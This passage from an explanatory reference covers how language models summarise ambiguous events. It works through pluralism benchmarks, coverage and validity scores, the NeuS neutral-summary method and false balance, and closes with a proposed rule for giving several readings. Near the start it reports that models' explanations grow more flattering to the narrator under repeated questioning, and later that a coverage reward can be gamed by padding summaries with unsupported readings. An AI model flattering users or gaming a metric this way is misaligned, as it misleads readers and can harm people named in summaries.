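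The explanations also became more favourable to the narrator. The researchers scored each one +1 if it reflected well on the narrator, −1 if it reflected badly and 0 otherwise. They then multiplied the score by 1/3 for a "possible" explanation, 2/3 for a "likely" one and 1 for a highly certain one, so a flattering explanation counts twice as much when the model calls it likely rather than possible. The average score rose from +0.04 in the first response to +0.18 in the last. A model graded the responses, and several of the eight models tested were small or old. Still, someone who kept asking "so was it a cover-up or not?" might get a firmer answer about the deleted emails than the evidence supports.

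Disputed facts are closer to the email case than social advice is. Fane and Surdeanu, in *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, tested four models on 1,139 disputed claims from Wikidata, a public database. None reliably acknowledged the dispute, and turning on their reasoning mode hurt more than it helped. Models treat ambiguous requests in a similar way. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) reports that models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 tended to guess what the user meant and answer straight away. A user can correct a wrong guess about their own request, but a reader of the email summary has no way of knowing the official's motive.

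### Covering the range of reasonable views

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call a response Overton-pluralistic if it includes every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. They contrast it with distributional pluralism, in which a model gives each answer as often as some population would. If 60 percent of people thought the official was innocent, a distributionally pluralistic model might write a charitable summary 60 percent of the time and an uncharitable one otherwise. Each reader would see only one reading, whereas an Overton-pluralistic model would include both in every summary.

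By their definition, an answer is reasonable if either there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it or large parts of the population would agree with it. The second condition suits questions of opinion but works badly for events. A rumour that the official had sold the emails wouldn't be worth including just because half the country believed it. A summary of an ambiguous event should therefore rely on the first condition.

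Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned the idea into a score. They recruited 1,208 Americans, each of whom answered three of 60 questions on subjects such as gun control, parenting and whether piracy is theft. Participants wrote down their own view, voted on other people's statements, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the responses of eight models represented their perspective. Software then grouped the people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. A response covers a viewpoint if that group's average rating is at least 4. The score for a question is

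coverage = viewpoints covered / all viewpoints found

The gun control question produced six viewpoints. OpenAI's o4-mini represented only two of them, supporters of stricter laws (about 61 percent of participants) and people with a mixed position (about 5 percent), so its coverage was 2/6, or 0.33. Weighting each viewpoint by its share of participants raises the score to about 0.66. The other seven models covered none of the six.

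Across all 60 questions, average coverage ranged from 0.35 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3, after adjusting for question difficulty. Even if a viewpoint counted as covered when at least one of the eight models covered it, the score would be only 0.69. The average popularity-weighted score was 0.48, below the 0.52 a model would get by satisfying only the largest group on every question. In a later run on the 15 political questions, which used a model to predict the human ratings, Grok 4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 scored 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19.

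A response can score low even if it includes every view. Participants rated whether they felt represented, and people with strong opinions often see fair coverage as hostile, so a response could describe a view accurately and still get a 3 from the people who hold it. The viewpoints also overlap. Participants approved of 49 percent of the statements by people outside their own group, and a question about firing government workers produced 19 groups, which is more readings than a summary needs.

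Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared coverage with an earlier study's ratings of political slant. Models with higher coverage tended to seem less neutral (correlation −0.41), but only seven models appeared in both studies, so this could easily be chance. Still, they offer the plausible explanation that a model can seem neutral by giving a generic answer that omits minority views.

A successor to this benchmark suggests that coverage also depends on the user. For *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) collected about 1,200 Reddit discussions, split the comments into separate claims, and checked how many of those claims a model's response covered. Coverage fell when the user revealed a belief. If that carries over to summaries, someone who says "I always knew she was crooked" might get a summary that omits the official's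 explanation. In peer review, the area chair asked for evidence that people also perceive the higher-scoring responses as more pluralistic.

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) goes a step further and trains models to cover a wider range of views. Rewarding coverage alone is risky, because a model can raise its score by adding readings that nobody has any reason to believe. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs coverage with a second score, validity. Applied to an event, the two are

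coverage = supported readings in the summary / all supported readings

validity = supported readings in the summary / all readings in the summary

Suppose the evidence about the emails supports two readings, that the deletion was routine and that the official was hiding something. The padded summary in this table adds, without evidence, that a rival blackmailed her and that she was selling the emails.

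| Summary | Readings given | Supported | Coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charitable | 1 | 1 | 1/2 = 0.5 | 1/1 = 1 |
| Open | 2 | 2 | 2/2 = 1 | 2/2 = 1 |
| Padded | 4 | 2 | 2/2 = 1 | 2/4 = 0.5 |

A tester should also count paraphrases of the same reading as one. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) reports that models overestimate how many viewpoints a set of arguments contains, so a model might list "she was tidying up" and "she was freeing space" as separate readings. Models also misclassified arguments that included a concession to the other side, so they might also misclassify a sentence like "She knew about the inquiry, but the deletion was routine", which defends the official but starts with the fact most damaging to her.

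Reporting these scores alongside the share of open summaries would be useful, because a summary can leave two readings open and still omit a third that the evidence supports.

### One neutral text or separate accounts?

An older approach to balance is to merge several slanted articles into one neutral text. *NeuS* (2022) did this with 3,564 sets of articles from AllSides. Each set contained a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning report of the same event, along with a neutral summary by an expert. The researchers trained BART, a small model even by 2022 standards, to write a neutral headline first and then a summary guided by it.

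The bias score is the total emotional intensity of the strongly positive or negative words in a text that the expert's summary didn't contain. The source articles scored 10.40, an ordinary BART summariser scored 3.32, and the headline-first version scored 2.53, a modest improvement over the ordinary summariser. The score matched human annotators' choice of summary in 80 percent of 50 comparisons. But because it is a sum, a short text scores lower than a long one with the same density of loaded words, so much of the drop from the articles may come from length.

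The paper's examples show how the method could fail. In one set of articles, Democrats in the House of Representatives had requested documents from 81 people and organisations linked to President Trump. A version of the model trained without the headline step copied the right-leaning article's opinion that an earlier investigation was "a waste of time and taxpayer money". The headline-first version avoided this but attributed the request to the wrong committee.

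Current models would probably make fewer mistakes like these, but a merged text has a more basic problem with ambiguous events. According to *NeuS*, summarisers reduce slant partly by keeping the information the articles share. Reports on the emails would agree on the deletion and its date but differ over the motive. A merged summary might therefore say only that an official deleted a folder of emails two days before an inquiry. It would contain no emotional words and score very well, but it would hide the disagreement and leave readers to connect the deletion to the inquiry themselves. Newer models also left out more names when Huang and colleagues asked them to merge articles fairly.

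Separate, attributed accounts keep the disagreement visible and show who said what. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) similarly proposes that a model respond to an ambiguous request with several answers, each with the interpretation behind it, because a single answer that covers everything tends to be wordy and to leave the interpretations implicit.

A summary can combine the two approaches by stating the agreed facts once, in neutral words, and then giving each account separately. *NeuS* also recommends showing the original sources alongside an automatic summary, which would help readers check the attributions.

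### Problems with giving several readings

Presenting two readings can mislead readers when the evidence strongly favours one. The usual example of this false balance is news coverage that gave the few scientists who doubted human-caused climate change about as much space as the many who accepted it. Even if each quotation was accurate, readers would get the wrong idea of how divided scientists were. Sorensen and colleagues accept that a badly defined range of reasonable answers could lead models to create false balance too. They propose that models state how much support each answer has, although they note that the models of 2024 struggled to do this.

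A summary of an event should drop a reading that the evidence rules out, or mention it only as a claim that turned out to be false. If a reading is weak but still possible, the summary should describe it that way. In the version of the email story with the deletion log, "software deleted the emails, though critics suspect a cover-up" would be false balance.

An open summary can still be short. The open email summary at the start of this reference has 36 words, compared with 22 for the charitable one and 24 for the uncharitable one. A headline has less room, but "Official deleted emails before inquiry; motive unclear" takes seven words, though it isn't perfectly open because it still places the deletion next to the inquiry. When a story has many possible explanations, a short summary may have to give the two best-supported ones and say that others exist.

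*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* reports that post-training shifts models toward longer responses that combine what the base model would have said in several responses. A strict word limit could therefore remove some of the readings from a summary. A user who wants a short summary with several readings should probably ask for both explicitly.

Many readers want an answer, and a list of possibilities can feel like an evasion. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) studies how models settle the meaning of contested terms such as "hate speech", and concedes that a model often has to choose one interpretation to be useful. But it argues that people tend to treat a model's response as the final answer, whereas they might think about a friend's response or argue with it. It also warns that a model's first interpretation can become the default when other people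 and systems reuse it. If one summary says the official "wiped" the emails, later summaries based on it may repeat the word but omit the colleague's remark that prompted it.

"Nobody has established why she did it" is an answer, even if a disappointing one. A reader who has to act can often find a step that makes sense on either reading. For example, the head of the official's department could preserve the backups immediately, since they would help clear her if she is innocent and serve as evidence if she isn't. *What Did They Mean?* similarly suggests looking for personal advice that protects the user whatever the other person intended.

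The hardest problem is that choosing which readings to list also frames the event. If a summary offers "routine" and "cover-up", readers may not consider whether the official's superior ordered the deletion. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* makes the same point about benchmarks, whose results depend on who proposed the views and who judged them defensible. Listing a suspicion also publicises it, which can hurt the official even if the next sentence calls it unproven.

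A model can limit this by including only readings that someone in the source proposes or that specific evidence supports, and by attributing each one. The standard of evidence for accusing someone still applies, so a summary may report what the colleague says about the official without calling her guilty. These steps don't help when the source is one-sided. If an article quotes only the colleague, the model shouldn't invent a defence, but it can say that the article doesn't include the official's account.

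### A rule for several readings

A summary should give several readings of an event if at least two have some supporting evidence, are not ruled out by established facts, and differ in a way that matters to the reader. It should also include how strong the evidence for each reading is and, if there is room, what would decide between them.

Blackmail fails the first condition because nothing in the email story suggests it, and the cover-up fails it once the reason for the deletion is known from the log. The second condition depends on the request. Someone who wants a list of this year's government inquiries doesn't need the dispute about the emails, but someone deciding whether to suspend the official does. If it's unclear what the reader needs, the model should include both accounts, because the extra clause takes only a few seconds to read and the official could lose her job if it's left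 out.

Under this rule, a summary of the original story could be:

"An official deleted a folder of emails two days before the government announced an inquiry. She says this was routine, and a colleague says she knew the inquiry was coming. Nobody has confirmed either account, and both could be true. Records of her earlier deletions, or a surviving copy of the folder, could help show why she deleted it."

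This takes 57 words. Readers can judge the strength of the evidence mainly from "Both could be true", which makes clear that the colleague's remark wouldn't disprove the official's explanation even if it were confirmed. The source doesn't mention any records or copies, so a strict accuracy check might mark the last sentence as unsupported. A user who wants only what the article contains can drop that sentence, and the remaining 38 words still leave the question open.
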